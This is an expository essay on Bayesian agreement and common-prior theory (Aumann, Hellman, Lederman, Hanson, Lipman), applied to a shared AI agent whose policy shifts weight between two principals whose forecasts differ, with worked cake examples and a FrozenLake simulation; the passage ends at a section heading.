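Reaching agreement can take a long time, and the early rounds may show no sign of it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall from their earlier work that two people can each repeat a different number for as many rounds as you like before one suddenly adopts the other's. They also prove, more generally, that any finite sequence of announced probabilities, however strange, could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, provided only that if either claims to be certain, the other agrees at once.

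In one example, two people each state a probability of 1/4 twice, and then both change to 3/4. Repeating 1/4 is informative because it rules out cases in which the speaker would by then have been certain one way or the other. In another kind of conversation, an expert repeats one number throughout while the other person's opinion varies before settling on that number. A negotiator whose opinion never changes may therefore just be better informed.

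This makes it hard to tell when principals have reached a belief equilibrium. Alice and Bob could repeat "90%" and "10%" to each other many times and still be one round away from agreement. They could also agree and later both change their minds. The principals could tell whether they had reached equilibrium if they had something like the baker's list, showing what the other would have said in every possible case, but two governments comparing forecasts of cyberattacks have no such list. How many messages two people need is a separate question, which matters when designing a procedure for them.

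### Agreement without the evidence

Two people can agree without having used all the evidence they hold between them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to Alice and the other to Bob, and asks each of them how likely it is that the coins match. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 1/2. She would have said 1/2 if she had seen tails, and the same goes for Bob. Both answers are common knowledge, but neither person learns anything about the other's coin from them, however often they repeat them. If they showed each other their coins, they would know immediately whether the coins match.

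The example of the twelve cakes has the same feature. If the box is large and the ribbon blue, the cake must be red, but Alice and Bob will each keep saying 1/4.

Lehrer and Samet (2011) give a business version in *Agreeing to agree*. Each of two firms knows only whether it is making a profit, and the question is whether both are in the same position. Lehrer and Samet show that two people with a common prior can have common knowledge that they agree on a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an event only if they also have common knowledge that neither knows whether the event has happened. If one of them might have seen something that settled the question, that person might have said 0 or 1, so the answer would not have been common knowledge in advance.

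According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, evidence is rarely wasted in this way. In their 1982 construction, two people who exchange probabilities reach, with probability 1 and in one step, the answer they would have reached by pooling their information. To see why, suppose Bob's coin is slightly bent and lands heads 51% of the time. Alice then puts the probability of a match at 51% if she has seen heads and 49% if she has seen tails, so Bob can tell from her forecast how her coin landed.

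This relies on Alice reporting her probability to the nearest percentage point and on Bob treating the last digit as informative. Negotiators who tell each other "about even" reveal nothing, so the waste is probably more common among real people than the theorem implies.

This waste matters when Alice and Bob share an agent. Suppose their robot can win them a prize by guessing whether the coins match. If it relies on the beliefs they have agreed on, it will be right half the time, but if it looks at both coins, it will always be right. Critch's footnote about persistent disagreement excludes disagreements that the machine could mediate. Alice and Bob have no disagreement to mediate, but the robot could still help them by collecting evidence.

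### What Alice needs to know about Bob's prior

In all these conversations Alice and Bob start from the same prior and know that they do. Now suppose their priors differ, with Alice putting red at 50% and Bob at 10%. Bob then receives some private evidence and reports that he is now at 50%. Alice has no private evidence. What probability should she now give red?

Bob's odds for red have gone from 1:9 to 1:1, so his evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 9. If Alice knows where he started, trusts him to have used Bayes' rule, and would interpret the evidence as he does, she can apply the same factor to her own odds without seeing the evidence. Her odds then go from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. But if she thinks he started at 50%, she will conclude that he learned nothing useful and keep her odds at 1:1.

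In general, she infers the likelihood ratio by dividing Bob's reported odds by what she thinks his prior odds were. The table shows how she would respond to his report of 50%.

| Where Alice thinks Bob started | Likelihood ratio she infers | Her new probability for red |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 25% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 10% |

The same report from Bob can therefore move Alice to almost any credence, so Critch's two wordings, common knowledge of posteriors and common knowledge of priors and observations, are not interchangeable. Suppose Alice wrongly assumes that Bob's prior was 50%. Both then openly say 50%, and neither wants to revise. They agree and are in a belief equilibrium, but if Bob happened to mention his actual prior, Alice would move to 90%.

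Suppose he does make the remark, and then describes all his evidence. Alice is now at 90% and Bob is at 50%. Her odds are nine times his, as they were at the beginning, and they have nothing left to tell each other. Their disagreement persists even though both have followed Bayes' rule, and it became apparent only because they learned more about each other.

The policy they would sign also changes. When both are at 50%, they can do no better than halving the cake every time, which gives each an expected utility of 20. At 90% and 50%, they can both do better. If the cake is green, the robot gives all of it to Bob. If it is red, the robot gives all of it to Alice with probability one-third and otherwise halves it. By their own beliefs, Alice expects 21 and Bob expects about 21.7.

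One might object that Alice should also learn from Bob's starting point, since he presumably had some reason to begin at 10%. This objection has force if rational people must share a prior.

### How far apart people with different priors can stay

Without a common prior, every step of the counting proof except the last still holds. If Alice's posterior for an event is common knowledge, it equals her prior probability of the event conditional on M, the set of states that are publicly possible. The same is true of Bob and his prior. So if both posteriors are common knowledge, they differ by exactly as much as they would if neither Alice nor Bob had received any private evidence. In the cake example, private tips from neighbours therefore can't explain the gap between Alice's 90% and Bob's 10%, provided both have updated correctly.

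Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, develops this idea into a general theory for two people. A person's current beliefs do not determine a unique prior. If we know only what Alice would believe after seeing heads and after seeing tails, we can't tell how likely she thought heads was. But Hellman shows that within a set of states like M, exactly one pair of priors, one for each person, fits their beliefs and matches in the probability given to each thing that Alice or Bob might privately observe. He calls this pair *balanced*. If the two priors are identical, they are a common prior.

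Suppose Alice suspects a trick and thinks the two coins have a 60% chance of matching, while Bob thinks 50%. Each then sees one coin. Under both balanced priors, each coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, but the priors differ by ten percentage points on whether the coins match. Alice will say 60% and Bob 50% whatever they see, so their commonly known posteriors also differ by ten points. Hellman proves that whenever two people have common knowledge of each other's expectations for some quantity, those expectations differ by exactly as much as the balanced priors do.

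He also covers a case in which the exact numbers are not common knowledge. If Alice and Bob commonly know only that her expectation is at least as high as his, they can't also commonly know that the gap between their expectations is larger than the gap between the balanced priors.

The gap can be zero even when the priors differ. If Alice and Bob disagree about the coins but have the same prior for rain, they can't have common knowledge of different posteriors for rain. Principals who want to agree on a policy therefore don't need a common prior about everything. The fixed-weight rule is enough if they agree on the questions that affect what the machine should do and what it will see.

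Hellman describes a test for a common prior, taken from the game theorist Dov Samet, that uses only current beliefs. Alice says what she expects a quantity to be, Bob says what he expects Alice's answer to have been, Alice says what she expects Bob to have said to that, and so on. A second series starts with Bob. The two people have a common prior if and only if, for every quantity, both series approach the same number. With the suspicious coins, the series that starts with Alice stays at 60% and the one that starts with Bob stays at 50%. Hellman shows that the limits are the expectations given by the balanced priors.

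For most ways of dividing up information, Hellman finds that sets of beliefs with a common prior are "nowhere dense" among all possible sets of beliefs, and concludes that they should be extremely rare. In the coin example, Alice and Bob each have two forecasts of the other's coin, one after seeing heads and one after seeing tails, so it takes four numbers to describe their beliefs. A common prior would be a probability distribution over the four outcomes of the two tosses, which has only three free numbers because the probabilities must add up to 1. Four numbers chosen arbitrarily will therefore usually fit no common prior.

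The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that common priors are rare among possible beliefs, not among actual people. People don't form their beliefs by picking four numbers at random. If Alice and Bob both learned what to expect from the baker's list, they would have a common prior.

### Disagreement between people who share a prior

So far, it may seem that a disagreement in a belief equilibrium always comes from different priors. People often use Aumann's theorem in this way. They observe that reasonable people disagree openly all the time, and infer that those people can't have a common prior. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that this inference is invalid. According to Lederman, a philosopher, Aumann's proof depends on four further assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out:

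- it is common knowledge which prior the people share;
- it is common knowledge that each of them updates by Bayes' rule;
- it is common knowledge that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- it is common knowledge that they update only on things that are true.

Weakening any one of these assumptions can allow people with a common prior to have common knowledge that they disagree. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* gives the simplest counterexample, which drops the assumption about Bayes' rule. In a version with cakes instead of the dissertation's numbered worlds, a baker picks one of six equally likely cakes, numbered 1 to 6. Cakes 1 and 6 are red, and the baker has picked cake 1. Arnheim can tell only whether the cake is one of the first three or one of the last three. Either way, he assigns a probability of 1/3 to the cake being red.

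Diotima can tell only whether the cake is one of the first two or one of the last four. It is one of the first two, so she correctly gives red a probability of 1/2. If it had been one of the last four, the correct answer would have been 1/4, but she would have mistakenly put half her probability on cake 6 and still said 1/2. She therefore says 1/2 in every case, and it is common knowledge that Arnheim is at 1/3 and she is at 1/2. They share a commonly known prior, and neither has made a mistake. But as far as Arnheim knows, the cake could be number 3, in which case Diotima would have said 1/2 by mistake, so he learns nothing from her answer.

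In another example, Alice is certain that the cake is red, and she is right. Bob thinks it could be green, and that even then Alice would be just as certain it was red. He therefore has no reason to defer to her, even though they share a prior and neither believes anything false. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's condition that one person's certainty must bring immediate agreement does not hold here, because Bob does not treat Alice's certainty as proof.

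The other two examples are more elaborate. Leo and Ulrich know that they have the same prior, but which prior it is isn't common knowledge between them, and they end up with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. In the last example, Clarisse judges the size of a rectangle from a distance, and her eyesight is so imprecise that she doesn't always know what she knows. She puts the chance that the rectangle is one of the extreme sizes at 1/2. Walter, who can't see it, puts the chance at 5/8.

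Lederman traces the problem to how modellers write down their assumptions. Aumann-style models impose Bayesian updating in every possible state, and anything true in every state of such a model is automatically common knowledge. The informal argument for the assumption supports only the much weaker claim that people do in fact update correctly. It does not show that each person can rule out a mistake by the other, or knows that the other can do the same.

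The dissertation concedes that its finite examples feel artificial. Diotima's hypothetical mistake has to be exactly large enough to keep her probability at 1/2, and any other mistake would have given Arnheim something to learn from. But the underlying worry is realistic. Two governments that compare forecasts of cyberattacks will each suspect that the other's analysts sometimes make mistakes, and will discount the other's forecasts accordingly.

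For a shared agent, the source of a disagreement affects how long it is likely to last. Arnheim could rule out cake 3 and would move to 1/2 if an auditor he trusted confirmed that Diotima had updated correctly. A policy that treated their disagreement as a reason to bet would then no longer be justified. An audit of Alice, at 90%, and Bob, at 50%, would find no errors and change neither probability.

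## Whether rational people must share a prior

Even if an auditor found no errors in Alice's 90% or Bob's 50%, they would still disagree, because they started from different priors. Some economists would object that the priors need checking too. They hold that if two people have all the same evidence and still disagree, at least one of them is irrational. If they are right, then apart from unusual cases like Diotima's, fully rational principals would never reach a belief equilibrium in which they disagree, and they would have no use for a shifting-weight rule.

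### The Harsanyi doctrine

The view that rational people must share a prior goes back to Harsanyi's work of the late 1960s on games in which players have different information. As Aumann explains it, Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Economists call this the *Harsanyi doctrine*.

1. Rational people with the same information have the same probabilities.
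2. Before Alice and Bob received any evidence, they had the same information, namely none.
3. So they started with the same probabilities, which are their common prior.

The first premise is very strong. Alice must respond to evidence consistently, and she must also respond exactly as every other rational person would.

The standard theory of rational choice does not support this premise. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions acts as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. The conditions only constrain how Alice's preferences relate to each other, so her probabilities can differ from Bob's. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let utilities differ between people but not probabilities, when Savage derived both separately for each person.

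One possible answer is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. When the robot lifts the lid, the colour of the cake may show that Bob's forecast was bad, but it can't show that he was wrong to like cake. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish the premise, because the colour doesn't determine what probability was reasonable beforehand. Determining that would take a rule for getting from no information to a definite number. The oldest such rule treats all possibilities as equally likely. It gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are red and green, but 1/3 if they are red, pale green and dark green.

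Another possible argument for requiring a common prior is that, without one, a theorist can explain any behaviour by choosing priors to fit it. Hellman, following Morris, denies that "anything can happen" without a common prior. Even if it could, that would be a reason for theorists to restrict their models, but it wouldn't give Alice a reason to change her mind.

Aumann saw that his own theorem could count as evidence against the doctrine, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He did not think this was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic biases. He also pointed out that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense if it is a way of exchanging information, but not if the difference between them is innate.

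### Beliefs about where priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson argues for common priors in a different way, starting from what Alice believes about herself. If she is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that an experimenter altered her brain to give her odd beliefs, she should probably give up the conviction. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) suggests that keeping it might be no more irrational than being more optimistic than her sister because of genetic chance.

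Standard models can't express this thought, because everyone's prior is common knowledge in them and nobody can wonder what prior she might have had. Hanson therefore adds a *pre-prior*. This is the probability a person would give to each combination of facts and priors if she did not yet know which priors she and everyone else would receive. His condition of *pre-rationality* links the two:

pre-prior probability of an event, given who received which prior = prior probability of the event

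Alice's prior should be the one she would reach by updating on which priors she and Bob were given.

Suppose Alice believes that a coin toss decided which of them would expect a red cake rather than a green one. Heads gave her a 90% prior for red and Bob a 10% prior, and tails would have done the reverse. She also believes that the toss had nothing to do with the baking, so her pre-prior must give red the same probability after heads as after tails. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 90% after heads and 10% after tails. To keep her prior, Alice has to believe that she would have expected green only in circumstances where green was more likely, and that Bob's prior adds no information about the cake beyond what hers does.

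Hanson's argument can then be set out as follows.

1. Rational people are pre-rational.
2. Alice and Bob agree that whatever gave them their priors treated them alike, so that red would have been just as likely if their priors had been swapped.
3. So they have the same prior.

Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each would have to think that his own prior tracks the size of the universe and that his colleague's does so only where it follows his. The ordinary rules of genetic inheritance don't support this belief, and Hanson adds that standard accounts of how children absorb a culture give it little support either.

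People can satisfy Hanson's condition and still have different priors, because their pre-priors can differ too. But they must then also disagree about how their priors arose. For example, two governments could keep different forecasts of cyberattacks if each believed that the other's analysts were trained in a ministry that rewards alarm. If two principals both attribute their different priors to an accident of upbringing, and both accept Hanson's condition, they have no good reason to keep them.

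In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018), Abram Demski discusses Wei Dai's counterexample to the claim that rational people must accept Hanson's condition. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that tossed coins have a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. The robot breaks no law of probability. To be pre-rational, it would have to regard the programmer's toss as evidence about every other coin, which is implausible. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position. But the robot has no pre-prior, and Demski can't see why a condition on pre-priors should bind an agent that has none. Hanson replied in the comments that he was proposing one constraint on rational belief, not a procedure for becoming rational.

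Once Alice and Bob accept that a coin toss gave them their priors, it is unclear what they should believe without a procedure. Demski takes Hanson to favour moving to the average of the species. One commenter on Demski's post defends this as a way to remove noise. Another imagines people who roll a die for each question and set their prior at a tenth of the result. Their average prior is 35%, and he sees no reason to think it more accurate than anyone's own number.

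Averaging helps in a limited sense. Suppose we penalize each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, counting a red cake as 1 and a green one as 0. If Alice stays at 90% and Bob at 10%, their average penalty is 0.41 whatever the colour. If both move to 50%, it is 0.25. But by her own prior, Alice expects a penalty of only 0.09 if she stays at 90%. Moving looks better to her only if she first stops trusting that prior, and Hanson has not shown that she must.

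### Changing a prior by thinking

In a 2020 podcast interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Critch called the assumption of a common prior extremely unrealistic. He thinks of a prior as something a person has had since before she met many other people. Genes and culture shape it, and even educated adults may have dealt mainly with people from their own culture.

Hanson could accept all of this, since genes and culture are the kinds of causes that he thinks can't justify keeping different priors. Critch's point is good evidence that actual principals will have different priors, but it doesn't settle whether they would be right to keep them.

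Filan replied that people can revise a prior by reasoning. He may have adopted a rule of inference that he once lacked, or he may change his mind about how much to favour simple theories. Either change would affect how he forms beliefs from the evidence he already has. People from different cultures could then hope to use argument to settle a difference in priors that Bayesian updating alone would leave in place.

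Critch agreed that this happens, but described it as "changing which Bayesian agent you are". In his view, real people are not Bayesian agents, because being one would take infinite computation. He called this a major shortcoming of the shared-agent framework, which models principals as changing their minds only when they observe something.

The exchange matters for the idea of a belief equilibrium. Two governments might share every intelligence report and reach such an equilibrium. If one of their analysts then noticed a mistake in how both had been reasoning about rare events, both forecasts would change, although neither government had received new evidence about attacks or the other's beliefs.

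### When shared evidence is enough

Perhaps priors don't matter much, because shared evidence will eventually overwhelm them. Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether nine in ten of a bakery's cakes are red or nine in ten are green. Alice starts at odds of 9 to 1 for mostly red and Bob at 1 to 9. They then see eight red cakes and two green ones. The six extra red cakes multiply both odds by 9⁶, or 531,441, so Alice ends at about 4.8 million to 1 and Bob at about 59,000 to 1. Her odds are still 81 times his, but both are now more than 99.99% sure that the cakes are mostly red.

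In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general theorem of this kind. Suppose every event that has zero probability for Bob also has zero probability for Alice. Then Alice is certain that, as they go on observing the same things, Bob's forecasts of all future observations will come arbitrarily close to hers. If the reverse condition also holds, Bob is equally certain that Alice's forecasts will approach his, and the argument for ignoring priors looks strong.

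The theorem does not apply if the principals disagree about what is possible. If Bob gives zero probability to the bakery making mostly red cakes, his odds are 0 to 1, and multiplying them by 9 any number of times leaves them at zero. Alice, who thinks mostly red is possible, then can't be certain that they will agree.

People may also disagree about how to read the evidence. Suppose a cake, either red or green, is permanently sealed in a box, and a sensor repeatedly reports its colour, with independent errors. Alice is 99% sure that the sensor is right nine times in ten. Bob is 99% sure that someone wired it backwards, so that it is wrong nine times in ten. Both start at 50% for red. After thousands of readings, nine in ten of them "red", two explanations remain: the cake is red and the sensor works, or the cake is green and the sensor is backwards. Alice is now 99% sure of red and Bob is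 99% sure of green. They make the same forecasts of the next reading, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but the evidence has moved them from agreement about the cake's colour to disagreement.

Alice and Bob differ a great deal about the sensor, but smaller doubts can also cause lasting disagreement. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the facts can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals.

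Merging is therefore most reliable for questions that later observations will settle. Principals who share a network guard can expect to agree eventually about how often its alarms go off. They may never agree about who is behind the attacks if all the evidence comes from sources that one of them distrusts. In either case, they must choose the guard's policy before most of the evidence arrives.

### People who never had a prior

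The Harsanyi doctrine is easiest to understand when there was an actual stage before the parties received different evidence. Alice and Bob both read the baker's list, and only later did one of them see the box and the other the ribbon. Two governments each have beliefs about cyberattacks, about the other's beliefs, and so on, but there was never a time when both knew only the same things.

A theorist can still describe the governments with a set of possible states and a partition for each government, but only one of the states is real. The others record what each government thinks the other might think. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) was responding to Aumann's claim that a certain kind of equilibrium in games follows from Bayesian rationality. That claim depends on a common prior, as Hédoin (2016) notes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*.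 Gul, an economist, argued that if the states only record current beliefs, the stage before the evidence is meaningless, and the doctrine therefore loses its meaning. If that stage is supposed to have been real, he found both the common prior and the idea of having beliefs about one's own actions problematic.

Aumann published a reply the same year. Hanson summarises his position as the view that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This restates the doctrine but doesn't explain what it requires of people who never had the same information.

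Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, interpret the assumption in terms of current beliefs alone. On their account, two people have a common prior, in a weak sense, if they do not openly disagree about any aspect of belief. An "aspect" can be the probability of an event or the expected value of any quantity, and they use an example of Gul's to show why including expected values matters.

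In the example, Alice knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and his probability for rain is either 40% or 50%. Alice doesn't know which, and she thinks the two equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. There is no event, apart from trivial ones, for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out a common prior. But they can't have one. Alice's beliefs imply that Bob's probability is unrelated to the rain, so a common prior would have to make rain equally likely whether he is at 40% or at 50%. Bob's beliefs require the same prior to make rain 40% likely in the first case and 50% likely in the second.

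### A test by betting

Offering them the right bet would reveal their disagreement. Here are Bonanno and Nehring's numbers, expressed as a ticket that pays in pounds.

| | Bob is at 40% | Bob is at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | £0 | £22 |
| No rain | £20 | £2 |

Alice values the ticket at £11 whatever the weather, since she thinks the two columns equally likely. Bob values it at £12 whichever number he holds. If Alice sells Bob the ticket for £11.50, each expects to gain 50p, and this is common knowledge.

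In any model with finitely many states, two people have a common prior if and only if there is no bet between them for which it is common knowledge that each expects to gain. According to Hellman and Pintér's *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024), Stephen Morris first proved a result of this type in his 1991 doctoral thesis, and Yossi Feinberg independently found an equivalent one.

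A common prior rules out such bets. Suppose Alice expects to gain from a bet whatever she might see. Then her average gain, weighted by the common prior, is positive. Bob's average gain is the negative of hers, so he can't also expect to gain whatever he might see. Conversely, if Alice and Bob have no common prior, there is a bet that both would accept. The priors that would fit Alice's current beliefs form a convex shape, and so do those that would fit Bob's. If no prior fits both, the shapes do not touch, so a flat surface can pass between them. The tilt of that surface gives the payments for the bet.

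The restriction to finite models is important. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* describes cases in which people can't agree to a trade before they receive their information but do agree to it afterwards.

The test does not depend on how anyone's beliefs arose. Hellman and Pintér illustrate this with five states, which could be five possible cakes. Alice can tell whether the cake is one of the first three or one of the last two, and Bob can tell whether it is one of the first two or one of the last three. Bob at first thought all five equally likely, while Alice gave a probability of 1/6 to each of the first three and 1/4 to each of the last two. Once Alice has looked, she thinks the remaining cakes equally likely, just as she would have starting from Bob's prior. Their original priors differed, but their current beliefs fit a common prior, so there is no bet that both would openly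 welcome.

The test does not show that people without a common prior are irrational. An outsider could buy the ticket from Alice for £11.25 and sell it to Bob for £11.75, making 50p whatever the weather. Economists usually regard someone who can be made to lose money whatever happens as irrational. But here the loss falls on Alice and Bob as a pair, and each made a trade that looked good by his or her own beliefs. As Critch told Filan, every individual in a system can be rational while the system as a whole is not. Alice and Bob could also keep the 50p by trading with each other directly or through a machine they share.

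### Beliefs rewritten as tastes

The ticket reveals a difference in beliefs only if Alice and Bob each value a pound the same whatever the weather. Multiplying the probability of an outcome by some number and dividing its utility by the same number leaves expected utility unchanged. Hanson mentions this in his later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, as one reason choices alone cannot settle the debate.

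We can rewrite the cake example so that Alice and Bob share a prior of 50% for red. To compensate, we multiply Alice's utility by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the cake is red and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is green. A whole cake is now worth 54 to her if it is red and 6 if it is green. Bob's utilities change in the same way, with the colours swapped. Alice still expects 27 from the policy that gives her the red cake and Bob the green one, and 20 from an even split. She makes all the same choices as before, but they now come from a strong preference for red cake instead of a strong expectation of it.

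After this change, the fixed-weight rule is enough. With equal weights and a red cake, giving Alice the whole cake scores 54, splitting it in half scores 36 + 4 = 40, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 6. The robot therefore makes the bet that Critch and Russell proved no fixed weights could produce. Their proof still holds because it assumes that neither principal cares about the colour. In general, whenever the common prior gives some probability to everything that either principal thinks possible, the shifting-weight rule is the fixed-weight rule applied to these rewritten utilities.

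If only people's choices mattered, the Harsanyi doctrine would be neither true nor false. Hanson notes that one could then assume either common or different priors without loss of generality. He rejects this argument because people mean one thing by "unlikely" and another by "unimportant".

The difference between beliefs and values also matters when principals negotiate. Bob's forecast of a green cake may give Alice a reason to reconsider her own forecast, but his liking for green cake gives her no reason to change her tastes. Demski similarly observes, in discussing Hanson's argument, that averaging your beliefs with someone else's seems reasonable if the difference is due to genetic chance, but averaging your values with theirs does not. The rewritten version specifies what the robot should do with the opinions it is given, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob decide whether to revise those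 opinions first.

### How much talk it takes to tell

Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3. They may have different priors, or a common prior and different information. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that no finite number of levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs is enough to tell which, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. The second-smallest version of its construction amounts to a baker with eight cakes. Alice and Bob share the prior that all eight are equally likely, but Alice sees the box and Bob sees the ribbon.

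| | White ribbon | Blue ribbon | Gold ribbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small box | 1 red, 1 green | 1 red | none |
| Medium box | 1 green | none | 2 red |
| Large box | none | 2 green | none |

The cake is in a small box with a white ribbon. Alice is at 2/3 and Bob at 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. Their beliefs about the cake and about each other's numbers are the same as if they had no evidence and simply had different priors. The difference is that Alice doesn't know that Bob knows her number. As far as she knows, the ribbon could be blue, and then Bob couldn't rule out a large box, which would have made her certain of green.

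Doubling the number of cakes moves the difference up one level. A list of 2,048 cakes matches the different-priors case through ten levels, far more than any negotiator could track. Lipman concludes that, for practical purposes, dropping the common prior is not very different from dropping common knowledge.

Lipman also shows that situations with a common prior are dense among all possible situations, meaning that every situation has one with a common prior arbitrarily close to it. This is compatible with Hellman's finding that they are nowhere dense, because the two measure closeness differently. Hellman keeps each person's information partition fixed and changes the probabilities slightly. Lipman counts two situations as close if they match through many levels of belief, even if the information behind them is very different. He admits that his measure has drawbacks.

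Alice and Bob can still learn something by announcing their numbers. In the eight-cake case, Alice's announcement of 2/3 rules out the large box, and Bob's announcement of 1/3 then rules out every ribbon but white. Alice moves to 1/2, and Bob follows. If they had different priors and no evidence, they would stay at 2/3 and 1/3. But they can make inferences from each other's announcements only if each trusts that the other means the same thing by the question.

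Critch doubts that people often get this far, and told Filan that common knowledge of a disagreement is much rarer than it seems. Two people might argue about whether everyone should have privacy from AI systems, and narrow the dispute to a prediction that people without it will be distressed. They both think they know where they differ, but one of them counts sweating and racing thoughts as distress and the other doesn't. In Critch's experience, more talk always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information, and shows that both people were wrong about what they disagreed on.

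This is only one person's experience, and clearing up a misunderstanding need not end the disagreement. But it is in tension with his own account of the shared agent, which assumes the kind of common knowledge he thinks is unrealistic. His views suggest that some disagreements would survive any amount of honest discussion because priors differ, but that two governments would seldom know theirs was one of them because they would lack common knowledge.

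## What follows when the disagreement persists

Suppose Alice and Bob are in a belief equilibrium. They have told each other everything relevant, but she still expects red cakes and he still expects green ones, and both sign a policy that follows the shifting-weight rule. A robot that divides one cake settles only one bet between them, but a robot that works for years settles another whenever it observes something they forecast differently, and the results accumulate.

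### How fast control moves

Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day. Alice thinks each cake has a 90% chance of being red, whatever the colours of the earlier ones, and Bob thinks 10%. Each red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 9, and each green cake divides it by 9. If Alice is right, ten cakes will typically include nine red and one green, which multiplies her relative weight by 9⁸, an average factor of about 5.8 per cake (9 to the power 0.8). At that rate, five cakes multiply it by 9⁴, or 6,561.

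The speed depends on how far apart the forecasts are. The table starts from equal weights and assumes that Alice is right.

| Chance of red according to Alice and Bob | Effect of one red cake on Alice's relative weight | Average effect per cake | Cakes until her weight is typically 1,000 times his |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | × 1.5 | × 1.08 | about 85 |
| 75% and 25% | × 3 | × 1.7 | about 13 |
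| 90% and 10% | × 9 | × 5.8 | about 4 |
| 99% and 1% | × 99 | × 90 | about 2 |

Eighty-five cakes amount to eighty-five observations, which a system that guards a computer network could make in a minute or two. Even a mild disagreement could then determine whom the system serves before anyone reviewed its work.

Before the first cake arrives, both principals expect to gain weight. By Alice's own beliefs, the average change in the logarithm of her relative weight is

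Σ P₁(observation) × log [P₁(observation) / P₂(observation)]

where the sum runs over everything the robot might observe next. This quantity, called the relative entropy, is zero if the two forecasts are the same and positive otherwise. Alice expects to see mostly the things that she considers more likely than Bob does, and those are the things that raise her weight. Bob's calculation is the same with the names swapped. If they start with equal weights, each expects to hold 82% of the total after one cake.

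At most one principal is right, and both may be wrong. Suppose half the cakes are red. Alice's relative weight then has no tendency to rise or fall, but it can still change a lot. After 100 cakes, the numbers of red and green will typically differ by about ten, which puts one principal ahead by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The leader would be no better a forecaster than the other principal, and a later run of the opposite colour could reverse the result.

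A principal who admits some doubt can limit how much relative weight they lose. Suppose Bob gives a 10% chance to Alice's whole account of the cakes and 90% to his own. He then gives anything the robot might observe at least a tenth of the probability she gives it, so her weight relative to his can grow at most tenfold. That may not be enough to protect his share, because if they start with equal weights, the robot gives Alice the whole cake once her weight is more than twice his.

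Suppose there are five cakes, Bob has no such doubts, the weights start out equal, and the value of the cakes adds up. The robot then gives each cake to the person whose colour has come up more often so far, including the current cake, and halves the cake if the colours are tied. Alice and Bob each expect a total utility of about 143 out of a possible 150, whereas halving every cake would give each of them 100. If Alice is right about the cakes, Bob will get 9 on average.

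### The frozen lake experiment

Desai and colleagues ran a small simulation of this process in FrozenLake, a standard test world in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. They put two goals in the grid. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes moves never fail. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The agent can always see where it is.

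The policy came from point-based value iteration, a method that finds good actions for a finite sample of the beliefs an agent might have, in this case 331 points. The first run was in a world where moves never fail, and the agent set off towards goal 2. Principal 1 gave each successful move a probability of 1 and principal 2 gave it 0.8, so each success multiplied principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by 1.25. By frame 9, eight successful moves in a row had multiplied that relative weight by about 6. The agent then turned and went to goal 1.

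Next they ran the same policy on slippery ice, where the first move failed. Principal 1 had claimed to be certain that this would not happen, giving it a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero at once and no later observation could restore it. The agent went to goal 2. In the earlier run, principal 2 had lost control only gradually, because its belief that the ice was slippery made successful moves only mildly surprising.

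Desai and colleagues worry that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. To see when this might happen, they estimated the loser's expected reward at each step of the two runs by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times, based on the loser's beliefs about the world, and averaging the rewards. On firm ice, principal 2 still thought the agent had a high chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when the agent changed direction and the estimate dropped sharply. On slippery ice, principal 1 could tell after the first slip that the agent would never reach goal 1.

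The anonymous reviews published by NIPS (2018) include complaints that the experiments were too few and too simple. One reviewer pointed out that the grid has very few states and the agent can see all of them, although the theorem covers worlds that the agent can't fully see. The runs are a useful illustration of the theorem, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would leave, since the simulated principals couldn't choose to. They also never reconsidered their views of the ice. A real person with principal 2's beliefs might have begun to doubt them after eight successful moves in a row, which had a probability of only about 17% under those beliefs.

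### Whether the loser will stay

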